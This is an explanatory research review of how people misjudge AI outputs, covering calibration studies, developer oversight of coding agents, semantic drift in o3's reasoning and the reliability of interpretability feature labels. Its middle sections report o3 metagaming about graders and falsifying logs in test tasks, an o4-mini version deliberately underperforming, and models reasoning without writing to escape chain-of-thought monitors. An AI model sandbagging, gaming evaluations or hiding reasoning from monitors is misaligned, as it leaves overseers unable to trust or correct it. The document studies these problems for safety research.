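The score rewards confidence in correct answers and doubt about wrong ones. GPT-4 had the best average of eight models at the 50% threshold (0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1) and the worst at the 99% threshold (0.379, compared with 0.392 for Alpaca, a much smaller model). At the 99% threshold, mistakes count so heavily that the score depends almost entirely on whether people doubt the model on questions it gets wrong, and they doubted GPT-4 slightly less on those questions.

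That second difference is small for a test with 500 pairs of questions, and the beliefs came from a program trained to predict people's judgements rather than from people using GPT-4. The survey is good evidence for the third link, that people draw false conclusions, but the simulated thresholds are much weaker evidence for the fourth, that these conclusions lead to bad decisions.

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) had participants make real choices for small payments. The researchers first gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT 3.5. It solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for people, and did no worse on the problems people found hard. Participants asked to predict its results still expected it to do worse on those problems, though they adjusted for difficulty only about half as much as participants predicting another person's results.

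In a second experiment, participants assigned 60 problems one at a time, either to a person or to the AI, and saw after each one whether it was solved. People could solve 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI could solve 66% of each, so the best policy was to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones. Participants then chose a final policy for ten problems of each kind. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants assigned it all 20 problems. That policy would solve about 13.2 of them, compared with 14.4 under the best policy. When participants saw the same AI presented as a "black box", only 15% assigned it all 20.

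This experiment supports the third and fourth links, since a false belief led to a worse decision and 60 rounds of feedback didn't correct it for everyone. However, the mistake was about ability rather than the meaning of a word.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people rely less on an AI tool after it fails at easy tasks than after it fails at hard ones. The experiment showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. Each participant saw one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They could then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. The researchers had also expected errors on simple diagrams to reduce bids more,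 because such errors are more surprising and make the tool seem less predictable. But the average bids were 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, too close to show a difference.

The researchers planted the errors, so the result is evidence about people rather than about any particular model. It suggests that an unusual pattern of errors doesn't always put people off, at least when they can see the errors clearly. In ordinary use, they rarely can. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a model can answer one prompt correctly and a similar one wrongly but confidently, and how users don't know in advance where its weak spots are.

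Newer models still have uneven abilities. In *TempoBench* (2025), leading models got 75% to 96% of steps right when simulating a system's behaviour, but they were much worse at identifying the minimal conditions that caused an outcome. When they got the causes wrong, they mostly listed unnecessary conditions. An engineer who sees an agent trace a program flawlessly might trust its explanation of a fault too much.

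### How readers judge a confident answer

A model assigns probabilities to its possible answers, and these often indicate how likely the answer it gives is to be right, but readers normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with readers' estimates, using GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o. The 301 participants each read the models' answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

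The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time, but readers' confidence was higher for it only 59% to 60% of the time. Readers also overestimated how often the models were right, though probably by more than they would in everyday use, because the researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure.

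Longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers did trust an answer less when it began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". So they understood expressions of doubt, but the models' usual explanations didn't convey how uncertain the answers were.

These findings support the third link, but the evidence on decisions is more complicated. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose an answer, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Most participants didn't know the subject well enough to improve on the model, so relying on it was often sensible even though they misjudged its accuracy.

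Several 2026 studies show that models' stated confidence is still unreliable. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models reported 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time. If an agent were equally overconfident about its fixes, an engineer who released 100 fixes would expect 12 to be faulty and get 21. The models were also more overconfident on harder questions, as people are.

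How well a model's confidence predicts its accuracy varies with the model and the task. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) found that all eight models it tested were overconfident on a difficult set of questions with images. The gap between confidence and accuracy was 10 points for the best model, Claude Sonnet 5, and almost 60 points for the worst. More confident answers still tended to be more accurate. But in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), the confidence of five out of six leading models was not useful for predicting whether they were right. Some models were consistently more confident than others, so differences in confidence mainly reflected which model had answered.

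In 2026, people still can't generally assume that a model knows the answer when it says "I'm confident," though the assumption is more reliable for some models than others. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, and two had better-calibrated confidence than the human tester. Newer models weren't always better than older ones, and the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated.

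### How developers check software agents

Experiments with quiz questions don't show what professionals do when they have code, tests and a deadline. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews from July and August 2025 with 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents. Twelve used agents every day.

The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started work. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, agreed on a plan with it and divided large jobs into small ones. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning. One developer said of the agent's thought process, "I don't read through every single thing it does".

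The developers did most of the checking afterwards. They had trouble reviewing code they hadn't written, partly because there was so much of it, and relied on four shortcuts. The right-hand column lists ways a misunderstanding could go unnoticed with each one.

| What developers relied on | What they inferred | How this could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agreed plan | The agent did what the plan described | The agent departs from the plan, or takes a word in it differently |
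| Passing tests | The code is correct | The tests don't cover the fault |
| A quick look at the code and the agent's summary | Serious problems would stand out | A familiar word used in an odd sense looks normal |
| The agent's judgement in an unfamiliar language or library | The agent probably knows best | The developer can't recognise an odd choice |

Test results are the best of these signals, because they don't depend on how the agent uses a word. But if the agent also writes the tests, any misunderstanding it has of the task may carry over into them. Several developers recognised that the shortcut is only as reliable as the tests, and one argued that people should take full responsibility for checking the tests.

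One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and was more confident when they agreed. Comparing answers this way helps if the agents make independent mistakes, but it helps less if both use a word in the same unusual way, as two similar models may.

Developers took these shortcuts selectively. One read and approved every line of production code because colleagues would need to know exactly how it worked. Others let agents work freely on prototypes that nobody would depend on. This is a reasonable way to divide limited attention if developers can tell which jobs are risky.

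The interviews support the fourth link because they show which checks people skip, and so where a false conclusion could go unnoticed. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers didn't count errors the developers missed. Twelve of the developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. People may check differently when agents work alone for a day or more.

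### Wrong about ability or wrong about meaning

The engineer might know exactly how the billing agent uses "tested" but wrongly believe that it never makes mistakes with currency conversion. Or they might judge its ability accurately but misunderstand "tested". A record of the agent's past errors would correct the first mistake, but it would correct the second only if whoever compiled it had checked the logs rather than copying "tested" from the agent's reports.

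Most experiments on how people interpret models' answers involve ability. Llama-2's arithmetic mistakes, for example, don't confuse anyone about what the numbers mean. *CogGym* (2026), which compares people and models on psychology experiments, has a clearer example of different concepts. In one experiment, participants learned that the numbers 15, 39 and 35 belonged to an unknown group and judged whether 41 was likely to belong too. Only two of 11 people thought so. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each answered yes in all ten runs, because all the numbers are odd.

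The models made no arithmetic error, and "odd numbers" is a reasonable rule, but people also considered that the group might contain only numbers in the teens and thirties. The researchers picked this case because the disagreement was so strong, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. It supports the first link but not the second, because the models stated their rule and an attentive reader could see the difference.

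If a model's "I'm sure" is unreliable, the model might mean what people mean by the phrase but overestimate itself, as people do. Or it might mean something different, using the phrase for any answer that resembles the confident answers in its training data, regardless of the probability it assigns to that answer. If the phrase became more reliable once the model had better information about its own errors, that would favour the first explanation.

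People also expect models to share their preferences, which could stop them from suspecting a difference in meaning. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked participants to make choices about risk, waiting for money and sharing with others, then predict what GPT-4o would choose for a user. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also tended to predict that GPT-4o would choose what they had chosen. An engineer who tells an agent to take only "reasonable" risks may likewise assume that it will consider the same risks reasonable as they do.

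### Whether experience or better calibration removes the error

A study by He and colleagues found no evidence that people with more experience of AI predicted GPT-4o's choices better. Participants projected their own preferences onto other people about as strongly as onto the model, but they predicted people's preferences much more accurately because other people are more like them than the model is.

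An improved model can even leave such users worse off. In the researchers' theory, people underestimate how far an AI's choices differ from what they want. Suppose they perceive half of the real difference, the loss from letting the AI decide equals the square of the difference, and deciding for themselves loses them 4 units through effort and error. If the real difference is 5, they perceive 2.5 and expect a loss of 6.25, so they decide for themselves and lose 4. If developers reduce the difference to 3, people perceive 1.5 and expect a loss of 2.25, so they let the AI decide and lose 9.

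Using a model may not correct a first impression either. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), 162 people completed three tasks with a GPT or Claude model whose description sometimes overstated or understated its abilities. Their ratings depended more on the description than on how well the model performed. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use can make people worse at oversight, because they practise the underlying skills less and grow tired of approving requests. Their position paper draws on other studies, many about earlier kinds of automation, so it is uncertain how much this affects people who oversee agents.

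Better calibration helps people judge a model's ability. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the model's wording matched its internal confidence, readers judged its accuracy better and were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions didn't improve, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell you the right one. Unlike these participants, an engineer can hold the release until someone has checked it.

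Developers can also make a model's stated confidence more accurate. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models expressed more confidence in an answer they had given than in the same answer from a user. Presenting the model's answer as if it came from the user reduced this overconfidence. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* recommends a more cautious approach, which is to group answers by stated confidence, have people check a random sample from each group, and use the results to estimate the answers' overall accuracy.

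However, calibration can't reveal a difference in meaning. If the billing agent calls a fix "tested" whenever tests exist, it can be 99% confident that a fix is tested and be right 99% of the time in its own sense of the word. The engineer would take that confidence as strong evidence that the tests had passed. A random check against the logs could expose the difference, but only if the sample included a fix whose tests hadn't run.

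Experience is most useful when mistakes are visible and follow a pattern. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had learned what an agent nearly always gets right and used that knowledge to guide it. While the tests run on every job, the engineer sees no mistakes from which to learn how the agent uses "tested", and each successful release gives them more reason to trust its reports.

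## Can overseers read a model's written reasoning when its words change meaning?

Overseers can still follow most of a model's written reasoning, but some familiar words may have changed meaning. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's model o3 came to use some everyday words in its reasoning to refer to whatever was checking or scoring it. Researchers noticed this only after reading a great deal of the reasoning themselves.

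Semantic drift, a gradual change during training in how a model uses a word, can make a chain of thought misleading even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. Suppose a model solves a hard problem after writing "check the scoreboard" where a person would have written "think about how they will grade this". Reinforcement learning then makes everything the model wrote before the right answer slightly more likely, including the odd use of "scoreboard". If nobody scores the wording, nothing corrects that use, and it could become normal after many rounds of training.

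### The strange vocabulary of o3

In 2025, OpenAI released o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. That September, Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study of it. They mainly wanted to train o3 out of covert actions such as lying and sabotage, but they also compared the words in its chain of thought with those in ordinary web text. Words such as "illusions", "overshadow" and "vantage" were far more common in the chain of thought. On a set of difficult science questions, "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in web text.

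Words such as "vantage" and "illusions" became more common in o3's reasoning during reinforcement learning. They appeared more often on science questions than in the tests for covert actions, which is evidence against o3 using them as a code for scheming. During a chemistry problem, o3 wrote "Let's vantage illusions parted", which gives a reader no information about the chemistry.

Asking o3 what the words meant didn't help. One user gave it a string of them and told it to keep thinking until it worked out the meaning. It counted letters, swapped in synonyms and tried simple ciphers, then started repeating the string, but it never recognized the words as ones it tends to write itself. Schoen doubts that this shows much, because a model might use a word in its reasoning and still fail to explain it when a user presents it. But Schoen and those who disagree with him about o3 accept that long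 repetitions of such words probably don't help the model reason.

Like the garbled report in the billing example, "vantage illusions parted" at least warns overseers that they haven't understood it.

### Ordinary words that came to mean oversight

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes a change that is much harder to notice. It examines versions of o3 saved during reinforcement learning that improved the model's abilities, before any safety training. In tabletop games, metagaming means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. Schoen and Nitishinskaya apply the term to a model that reasons about scoring or oversight that isn't part of the story in its task.

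The researchers concentrated on five invented tasks. One tests whether the model falsifies a log when it has to record measurements that exceed a limit. In another, the model fills in a private survey about its future powers and then has to give a copy of its answers to a safety board, which will refuse the powers if the answers seem too ambitious.

The researchers tracked what o3 was referring to when it wrote "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". It rarely used these words early in training. Later it used them more often, and a growing share of the uses referred to something outside the story, such as whoever might be monitoring the model or whatever would score it. The researchers needed extensive manual review to find these terms because people also write about watchers and scoreboards, so a comparison with web text doesn't pick them out as easily as it does "overshadow".

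In the billing example, suppose the software includes an aggregator, a program that adds up each customer's charges. The agent writes, "The aggregator won't look at this file, so I can leave it." The engineer takes this as a remark about how the software totals bills. But if the agent uses "aggregator" to mean whatever will score its work, it has written that it is skipping the file because nobody will check it, and the engineer has misread that evidence.

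Learning a model's vocabulary once may not be enough, because what its words mean can keep changing. Suppose "scoreboard" refers to grading in 10% of its uses early in training and in 90% later. An overseer who studied the early version and concluded that the word nearly always refers to something in the story would misread most later uses.

The measured change depends partly on interpretation, because someone has to judge from context what "watchers" refers to. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also chose their five tasks for technical reasons and don't present them as a representative sample. These words also aren't hard to understand once a reader suspects they have an unusual meaning. "Watchers might check" is close to what a person might write, and critics of the study compare such terms to ordinary jargon. Still, readers can misread jargon that looks like plain English.

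A similar problem arose with GPT-5, a later OpenAI model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, observed that GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred that it was being evaluated but named the wrong organisation as the evaluator, such as the AI safety group Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that this may not have been a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything related to AI safety or testing. In their five tasks, "Redwood" appeared more often than "OpenAI", usually in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment. It occasionally appeared alongside topics such as mine safety, apparently when the model was recalling similar tasks that may never have existed.

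The model would write the same sentence whether it held a false belief or used "Redwood" for a broader concept, as people use "hoover" for any vacuum cleaner. As with "tested", researchers could tell these apart by correcting the belief and seeing whether the model keeps using the word. The difference often doesn't matter to an overseer who only wants to know whether the model has recognised a test. But a program that searches the text for "test" or "evaluation" would miss the remark, and one that counted every "Redwood" would include remarks about safety in general.

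Even people who know o3's text well disagree about what some of its words mean. o3 often wrote "Myself" where a person would write "I". Schoen thinks this often refers to the voice that writes the reasoning, as opposed to ChatGPT, the assistant that answers the user. One critic first thought so too, but came to doubt it because most of the examples made just as much sense with "I". o3 also wrote about an "autop grader". One reader took "autop" to be the name of a specific program. Schoen thought it was more likely a general term for the testing system, because he had seen it in many different phrases.

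### When "evaluation" and "training" run together

A model's developers distinguish evaluation, which measures the model's behaviour, from training, which changes it, and from deployment, where the model's actions affect real users. o3's reasoning did not keep evaluation and training separate. In one attempt at the log task, it wrote about how "the evaluation" might classify its response, and then about what "the training environment" might look for. In the survey task, it used "reward", "grade" and "score" interchangeably.

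Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that this made it hard to answer apparently simple questions, such as whether the model thought it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The answer matters because developers need more realistic tests if a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test, but need to look at what training rewards if it behaves well because it expects training to reward good behaviour.

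The question may have no answer if the model has a single category for any situation in which something scores it. The model would not be concealing anything, like the jade owner who didn't know jade was two minerals. If an overseer insists on a "yes" or "no", the answer will depend on how they asked.

Alternatively, o3 may have had both concepts but used the words for them interchangeably, as people often do with "exam" and "test". One experiment on its internals supports the first explanation. In a method called steering, researchers take the difference between a model's internal activity on texts about evaluation and on texts about deployment, then add it to the model's activity while it works. If o3 relied on this distinction, steering it towards "deployment" and towards "evaluation" should have had opposite effects on its behaviour. The results were mixed, and on some tests steering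 in either direction stopped the model from misbehaving. Schoen and Nitishinskaya conclude that "eval vs deployment" isn't the right concept for this model. However, they also had mixed results with several other pairs of concepts, so the method may have worked badly.

Testing, training and deployment are also becoming less distinct in practice. Developers monitor deployed models, build tests from real tasks and can use deployment records to train the next model. A model that groups these situations together may be describing its circumstances fairly accurately, but without the distinctions its overseers need.

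### What a rise from 2% to 20.6% can mean

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. During o3's capabilities training, the share of alignment tests in which it explicitly wrote that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though the training included no alignment tests. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero, although metagaming in the broader sense increased there too.

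Longer reasoning doesn't seem to explain the increase, because in the log task metagaming became steadily more common while the length of o3's reasoning hardly changed. Statements such as "This might be an alignment test" can also affect what the model does. In the 2025 study, Schoen and colleagues removed such statements from models' reasoning or inserted them, and this changed how often the models took covert actions.

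That result is important because some researchers doubt that such text means much. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes work in which removing half of the reasoning barely affected a model's performance. Misunderstanding a passage makes little difference if the passage doesn't influence what the model does. Remarks about tests did influence the model's behavior, so misreading them could matter.

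Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that the tenfold rise occurred because o3 became more inclined to bring up the possibility of a test, rather than more able to detect one. When researchers asked it afterwards to tell test transcripts from real ones, it had not improved significantly.

A variation on another task supports this. In both versions, the instructions tell the model that it is being evaluated, so it has nothing to detect. In the usual version, a score above a certain threshold will block the model's release, which gives it a reason to do badly on purpose. In the altered version, a score below the threshold will block its release. The researchers tried many definitions of "evaluation awareness", and under all of them it increased substantially during training only in the usual version. Since the model had the same information about the test in both versions, the measure reflected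 what the model had reason to think about.

A model can also recognise a test without knowing what the test is for. In the 2025 study, researchers trained a version of o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, against covert actions. It never deliberately did badly on this task in 600 runs. After further training to improve its abilities, it did so in 14, often because it had concluded that the developers wanted a low score. The researchers left this analysis out of the final paper because they had no time to validate it properly.

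Changes in vocabulary could also distort the count. Suppose a model recognises 30% of tests throughout its training. A monitor detects 90% of these cases when the model writes "evaluation", but only 30% when it uses a less obvious word such as "watchers". If the less obvious words make up 10% of cases at first and 50% later, the measured rate of awareness will fall from about 25% to 18%, even though the model still recognises 30% of tests.

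A real fall can be just as hard to interpret. Between the end of this training and the release of o3, metagaming in the log task fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for the reasons its developers intended, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still trying to determine which. In the task about blocked release, metagaming rose to 54.5% and misaligned actions to 10.8%.

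Such reasoning seems to be rare in everyday use. The researchers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with OpenAI's coding agent inside the company and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

### Whether drift is what training normally produces

Schoen expects semantic drift whenever developers use reinforcement learning that scores only results and do nothing to prevent the drift. Critics think o3 is an outlier. They find the reasoning of models from Google, DeepSeek and several other companies much closer to ordinary English, even though some of these models are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning. If strange language made models better at solving problems, the best models should use it. The critics therefore attribute o3's strange language to flaws in how OpenAI trained it.

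Their argument works better against compression than against aimless drift. Developers often penalise long reasoning because it costs money, and this could push a model to pack more meaning into fewer words. One critic looked for signs of this in DeepSeek V3.2, whose reasoning becomes clipped as it goes on. In a puzzle about animals, the model shortened "Dog" to "Dg", although it reads "Dog" as one unit of text and "Dg" as two. A passage with these abbreviations took 92 units, compared with 89 when written in full words. Another model-written text contained a wrong Chinese character that sounds the same as the right one, a common slip for people who type Chinese phonetically. The critic concluded that such models are imitating people's hurried notes, not inventing an efficient code.

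A word's meaning can also drift aimlessly, without saving any space, if nothing keeps it fixed. The same critic thinks this is unlikely too, but concedes that the evidence from DeepSeek isn't relevant to it.

Schoen also reports that versions of o3 from before its safety training write far fewer repetitions like "disclaim disclaim illusions" than the released model, so safety training probably caused most of them. The worst gibberish is therefore poor evidence about what reinforcement learning does by default. The shift in how o3 uses words such as "watchers" is much better evidence, because it happened before safety training. The critics reply that even o3's earlier reasoning is harder to read than that of any other model they have used.

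DeepSeek's R1-Zero comes closest to being a model trained without countermeasures. DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of readable reasoning, and reported that its reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages. The company then trained its successor, R1, on readable examples. Schoen sees R1-Zero as a sign of what happens by default, while the critics point out that it was still easier to read than o3. Mixing languages is also different from semantic drift, because someone who reads both English and Chinese can understand a sentence that switches between them.

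### How one legibility result fell apart

Much of the debate relied on *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a study by Arun Jose. Jose gave models 100 difficult science questions, sampled three answers to each, and had GPT-4o score how illegible the reasoning was. R1 averaged 4.30, with higher scores meaning harder-to-read text, and some of its reasoning was complete nonsense.

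Jose used R1 through an outside company that hosts the model. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeats the test with the same code but a different hosting company. The table compares the results, using percentages recalculated from Jose's data.

| | Jose's provider | Second provider |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.30 | 2.28 |
| Reasoning that scored 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Reasoning that scored 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
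| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

With the second provider, R1's reasoning was easier to read and its answers were better. On the questions that had produced the worst nonsense, it was wrong 48% of the time instead of 78%. The simplest explanation is that the first provider had set up the model badly. Jose found this convincing and acknowledged that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He added that unreadable reasoning might still help a model somewhat, even if less than readable reasoning would, and that this would be a concern for monitoring.

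Jose had scored R1-Zero at 4.59 by the same method. The repeat test didn't cover R1-Zero, so we don't know how much of that score reflects the model and how much reflects its set-up.

The correction removes some of the evidence that reinforcement learning makes reasoning unreadable, but it has little bearing on semantic drift, because a sentence like "the watchers might check this" is legible even if its words have changed meaning. To detect drift, researchers have to work out what a word refers to in many passages and compare versions of a model from different points in its training. OpenAI did this for o3. Most of the evidence that other models' reasoning is normal comes from readers who found it clear, and they could have missed the same kind of change.

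### What the GPT-5 models and Claude add

Published reasoning from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contains some of the words that o3 uses unusually often. OpenAI may have trained these models on text written by o3, or built all three from the same base model. If either explains the shared words, the three models are one example of drift instead of three, and the newer two add no further support for Schoen.

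According to OpenAI's safety documentation, Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the text units in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. But the foreign words often made sense in context, so a reader with a dictionary could usually recover their meaning.

Claude's reasoning has generally been clear English, but it is disputed whether this shows that drift is avoidable. Anthropic used to score the reasoning itself during reinforcement learning, which could have kept it readable. Anthropic says it stopped doing this from Claude 4.5 onwards, but that those models first learned from reasoning written by earlier ones. Schoen concludes that no Claude model has been free of this pressure. The critics reply that the newer models stayed readable without the direct pressure, which is what we would expect if models that start with readable reasoning tend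 to keep it.

We also can't assume that training pressure on a model's written reasoning makes it clearer. OpenAI's safety training of o3 included examples of reasoning, and the repetitions got worse. OpenAI also accidentally scored some later models' chains of thought. Redwood Research, in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, found OpenAI's evidence that this did little damage mostly persuasive and said it removed about 80% of the added concern. Even so, outsiders often can't tell which models were trained with such pressure.

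Each side accuses the other of explaining away any evidence against its view. It is hard to see what observation could count against drift if Schoen attributes every model with readable reasoning to hidden pressure from its developer. The critics' view has the same problem if they attribute every case of strange reasoning to a fault in the model's training.

Reinforcement learning changed what o3 used some words to mean, and this didn't require anyone to intend it. No one knows whether this happens by default, because no one has compared otherwise identical models, with and without pressure to write readably, and tracked what their words mean. The critics are probably right that models needn't become as strange as o3. But a model that writes fluent English and uses three or four words in its own way is a bigger worry for an overseer than one as strange as o3.

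### Altered meaning or unwritten reasoning in late 2026

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This might be because Astra's words have drifted further from their human meanings, or because it does more of its reasoning without writing it down. These causes need different remedies, because overseers can learn a word's new meaning but can't recover unwritten steps by reading more carefully.

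Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives three reasons why OpenAI, where he is chief scientist, can rely less and less on monitoring chains of thought. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of these interactions. Models have also become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. And they have become much more capable without written reasoning. He does not list changes in the meaning of words as a reason.

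Tests by the UK AI Security Institute illustrate the third reason. Researchers gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, Astra could solve problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could solve only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

Better basic training seems to be one reason models need less written reasoning. Developers first train a model to predict text and measure its remaining uncertainty as perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further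 evidence for this link. If the link holds, ordinary progress in AI will keep making written reasoning less necessary.

A model's design can have the same effect. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, discusses a news report that Astra uses "recurrent depth", which lets a model do more thinking before it has to write anything. This weakens the argument that long reasoning must pass through the text. If a task takes 1,000 steps in a row and a model can do 100 of them between one piece of writing and the next, it must write something at least nine times before it finishes. If it can do 200, it must write at least four times. In response to the report, Pachocki said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of the depth of GPT-4, a model from 2023. If so, Astra still has to write during long tasks, but overseers may see fewer of the intermediate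 steps.

Wang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over what its chain of thought contains. This is a third possibility, besides words changing meaning and the model not needing to write some of its reasoning down. A model with such control could leave out an incriminating step even if it uses every word in its ordinary sense.

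*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the institute's report (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), likewise concludes that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. The proposed explanations mostly concern what models leave out, so unwritten reasoning and models' greater control over what they write probably explain more of the decline than words changing meaning.

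That judgement is tentative, because the usual measurements would barely detect a change of meaning. Testing a model on mathematics without written working can't show what "aggregator" means in its reasoning, and neither can testing how well it controls its text. If a monitor reads "the aggregator won't look at this file" and sees nothing wrong, the result is a missed case, just as if the model had written nothing. Researchers could estimate what share of missed cases is due to changed meanings by giving the monitor notes on how the model uses its unusual words and counting how many more cases it catches.

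The two problems may also make each other worse. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could work out what "watchers" meant in o3's reasoning because o3 wrote at length about who might be checking and what they might see. A model that writes down little of its reasoning might leave only "aggregator fine, moving on", and the engineer would have little else to help them guess what the aggregator was.

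## Do the labels given to a model's internal features describe what the features do?

Labels on a model's internal features usually fit the clearest examples, but many are wrong about other cases or about how the feature affects the model's output. Probes that detect lies have become much more accurate, but they may miss cases where a model sincerely misuses a word, because the model isn't lying.

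According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic wants to monitor models' internal activity directly, partly because models are doing more reasoning that they don't write down. If an agent no longer writes that it is skipping a check, a feature labelled "skipping a check" might still reveal it. But the label is human language too, and an overseer can misread it as the engineer misread "tested".

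### How a feature gets its name

A feature can be a single neuron (one of the model's units) or a direction (a fixed combination of many units). Researchers often find directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's internal activity from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time.

One dictionary can contain tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually have another model write the labels. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure. Researchers run a large collection of text through the model and record how strongly each feature responds to each passage. For each feature, they give the passages with the strongest responses, often about five, to a second model, which writes a short description of what those passages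 have in common.

Someone who looked only at the five fixes the billing agent was most certain about could wrongly conclude that it uses "tested" to mean that the tests ran and passed, because that was probably true of all five.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of labels from a public database that failed in this way. One feature had a label about web development instructions, but it responded to code in the programming language Dart, and new text that fitted the label didn't activate it at all. Another had the label "third-person singular verbs", but it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The label correctly describes "Hates", but it also covers thousands of verbs that the feature ignores.

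A label can also be too narrow. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes a test for each error. To find labels that are too broad, researchers have a model write new text from the label and check whether the feature responds. To find labels that are too narrow, they have a model judge whether the label matches passages known to activate the feature. The label "timers in Dart" would pass the first test for the Dart feature, because everything it covers activates the feature, but it would fail the second. *FADE* (2025) combines four such measures and finds that methods relying on only one measure often produce incomplete or misleading descriptions.

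Even a label that perfectly describes what activates a feature may not describe what the feature does. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to sentences about business competition and makes the model more likely to write about war. Together, these suggest that the feature produces phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". An overseer who saw only a label about business would not expect the feature to be related to war.

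Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether labels describe a feature's effects by amplifying the feature while a model wrote, then doing the same with two random features. A judge model picked which of the three sets of text matched the label. For one group of features in Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, it chose correctly about 49% of the time with standard labels, compared with 33% by chance. If the judge guessed whenever a label didn't help, the labels helped for only about a quarter of the features. Some of those failures may be due to the difficulty of the test, since amplifying a feature too much can garble the text. Labels based on the words a feature makes more likely did better on this test but worse at predicting what activates the feature, and labels that used both kinds of evidence did best overall.

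### Testing features labelled "reasoning"

Researchers often look for reasoning features by comparing a model's activity on step-by-step solutions with its activity on other text. They then treat the features whose activity differs most as part of how the model reasons. However, those solutions contain words such as "wait" and "let" more often than other text, so a feature could be responding to the words alone.

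Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, selected in this way the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text in each of several models and layers. They then tried to prove the "reasoning" label wrong. Their first test inserted a few of the words that most activated a feature into web text that contained no reasoning. If the label was right, the feature should not have become more active. In the main experiments, between 45% and 90% of the features became measurably more active, although for some the effect was small.

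The researchers then tested 248 of the features that had passed. They had Gemini 3 Pro guess what each feature really responded to and write two kinds of passage:

- **Text without reasoning that might activate the feature.** This counted against the label if the feature responded more than half as strongly as it did to the best real example.
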